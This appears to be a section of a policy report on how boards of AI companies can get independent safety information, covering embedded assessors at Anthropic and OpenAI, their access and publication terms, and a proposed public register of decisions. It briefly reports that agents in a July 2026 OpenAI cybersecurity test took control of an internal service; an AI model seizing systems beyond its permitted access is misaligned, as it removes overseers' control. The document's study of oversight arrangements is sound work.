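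Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system that collects reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and removes their names before sharing the reports. People use it partly because NASA neither employs nor punishes them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The system has attracted more than two million reports, but its effect on safety is hard to separate from everything else that has made flying safer.

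After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing created a board safety committee and promoted an internal reporting channel. In 2024, an expert panel convened by the regulator still found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety. It also found that managers could retaliate against some safety staff through decisions about pay and furloughs.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

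An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who has access inside an AI company, under agreed terms, to check its safety work. Both companies promised such access in September 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access, and compared the arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its publications. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

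The comparison with bank examiners is limited because examiners have legal powers and their agency can order a bank to change, while METR depends on an agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic can also turn evaluators away. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

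OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements it made with four organizations in November. The next table compares their main terms. Details on METR's and Goodfire's work at OpenAI come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it can examine | What it can publish | Can it report to the board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad, employee-like access | Its own conclusions; Anthropic can redact confidential information | Unclear |
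| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents, for six weeks | Its own report, but no results on models OpenAI uses only internally | Yes, its full findings go to the SSC |
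| METR at OpenAI | Bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitors | Its own conclusions, subject to redactions and delays | Unclear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | What it learns as the work progresses | Unclear; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the clearest route to directors. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will get Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce must first take disputes about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate them to executives and the SSC, and if that fails, it can approach the SSC directly. This is a change for the SSC, because OpenAI said in 2024 that company leaders brief it on safety evaluations.

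That route matters most for the models Transluce can't write about in public. OpenAI will let Transluce examine at least one internal-only model, and the prototype behind most of the trouble in July 2026 was also internal-only. If Transluce finds something alarming in such a model, the SSC may be the only body outside management that hears of it. The committee would then have to act without outside pressure, and the public would have no way to know whether it had.

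Anthropic's directors and trustees may already have the rights they need to get this information. The company can redact METR's reports before publication, so it must see a fuller version than the public does. Its directors should be able to demand that version under Delaware law, and its trustees could ask for it under their information agreement. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that could help competitors, and that reason doesn't justify withholding the information from the board.

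These redactions can be extensive. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had the right to disclose this and to describe the important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what it means. This is still better than METR's older terms, under which Anthropic could have vetoed a review entirely, as Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed. Anthropic made no redactions to their review.

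OpenAI's terms have improved too. A year earlier, it reviewed and approved assessors' publications in advance, and its contracts made the outputs of unreleased models confidential, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). But the new access falls short of what Sam Altman promised in September, when he also spoke of "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that.

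Apollo Research's evaluators face the tightest restrictions when talking to OpenAI staff. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts them, they must inform the company before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that employees "help you find your blind spots".

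OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The limits on conversations are still a drawback, because individual employees had seen the warning signs of May and June 2026. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, OpenAI will hear of it before any substantive conversation, which could deter people who don't want their managers to know. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports a warning from Nightingale's researchers that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain such limits in public as essential to the agreement.

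Even with unlimited access, assessors could not answer every question. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk about "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring it. Unlike accountants, who can check a company's books against an existing standard, safety evaluators often have to defend the standard as well as the result. Directors would therefore learn more from an assessor's evidence and doubts than from a pass alone.

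Assessors must also remain independent of the companies that choose them. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work than an independent assessment, and noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

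### A public map of who decides

An October 2026 proposal would make it easier for directors to see where decisions happen. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want AI developers to publish who holds each important power, including who can stop a training run or a release. This would amount to a public map of the company's governance. Each consequential decision would also go into a register before anyone acted on it, recording:

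- who supplied the evidence
- who challenged the decision, and what they said
- who made the decision
- whether the company could still stop or undo it
- what happened afterwards.

An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary that names the decision-maker. Only the supervisor would see the names of those who objected, so that junior employees could object without being punished for it. The register would also cover decisions made before a release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to call minor, because these can make the release almost inevitable.

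Directors could use such a register even without the outside supervisor. The entry for OpenAI's decision to resume its cybersecurity tests on July 7 would have named the person responsible and the evidence they had. A director reading it might have asked whether anyone understood how the agents had taken control of an internal service. The register might also show that nobody had clear authority over some kinds of test.

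Management writes the register, so it can leave decisions out or define them narrowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company may also record objections only after it has decided, too late to affect the decision. They also argue that a record is useless if it has no consequences. They suggest measuring how many decisions changed after a challenge. This number is harder to fake than a description of the process, though a company could raise it by collecting trivial objections.

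Publishing the map takes few resources and reveals nothing about how to build a model, so one company could do it without waiting for the others. No leading AI developer is known to have adopted the full proposal, but other industries already use parts of it. Before a rocket launch, a single station can pause the countdown, and any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compared fifty older mechanisms and found that almost all began as one simple rule. A list like this probably favors rules that lasted, so it is weak evidence that a new rule will last.

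### Objections to giving directors more sources

Hiring ten specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $10 million a year, which is little for companies of this size and less than 0.01% of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026. Delay is a more serious problem. Suppose the independent test in the earlier example also failed 5% of safe models. Of every 1,000 models, it would fail 80 unsafe ones and 45 safe ones, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. Directors would need a quick way to check a failure before holding up a release for months.

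Companies also worry about leaks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, partly because they feared embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. The worry is reasonable, since METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

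But most of these risks come from publication or from outsiders holding the data. An internal auditor or the board's own engineer can work on the company's computers and report to directors who already have a duty of confidentiality. Having an employee watch would protect secrets, but few people will criticize their manager in front of a colleague. OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is no reason to make the SSC wait for the findings.

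Managers may tell a board less if they think it is spying on them, as the theory of friendly boards predicts. Engineers might also write fewer candid notes if they expect auditors to read them. An independent source partly offsets this, because managers gain less by hiding something the board will probably discover anyway. Directors can also reduce the problem by making checks routine and, like the aviation regulator, not punishing people who promptly report their own mistakes.

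Finally, directors could receive more information than they can read. An auditor, a risk officer, a hotline and five assessments could produce hundreds of pages a month, and directors may miss a warning on page 180. A single page listing every point on which the auditors, the assessors or the safety staff disagree with management, written by someone who doesn't work for management, might help more than longer summaries.
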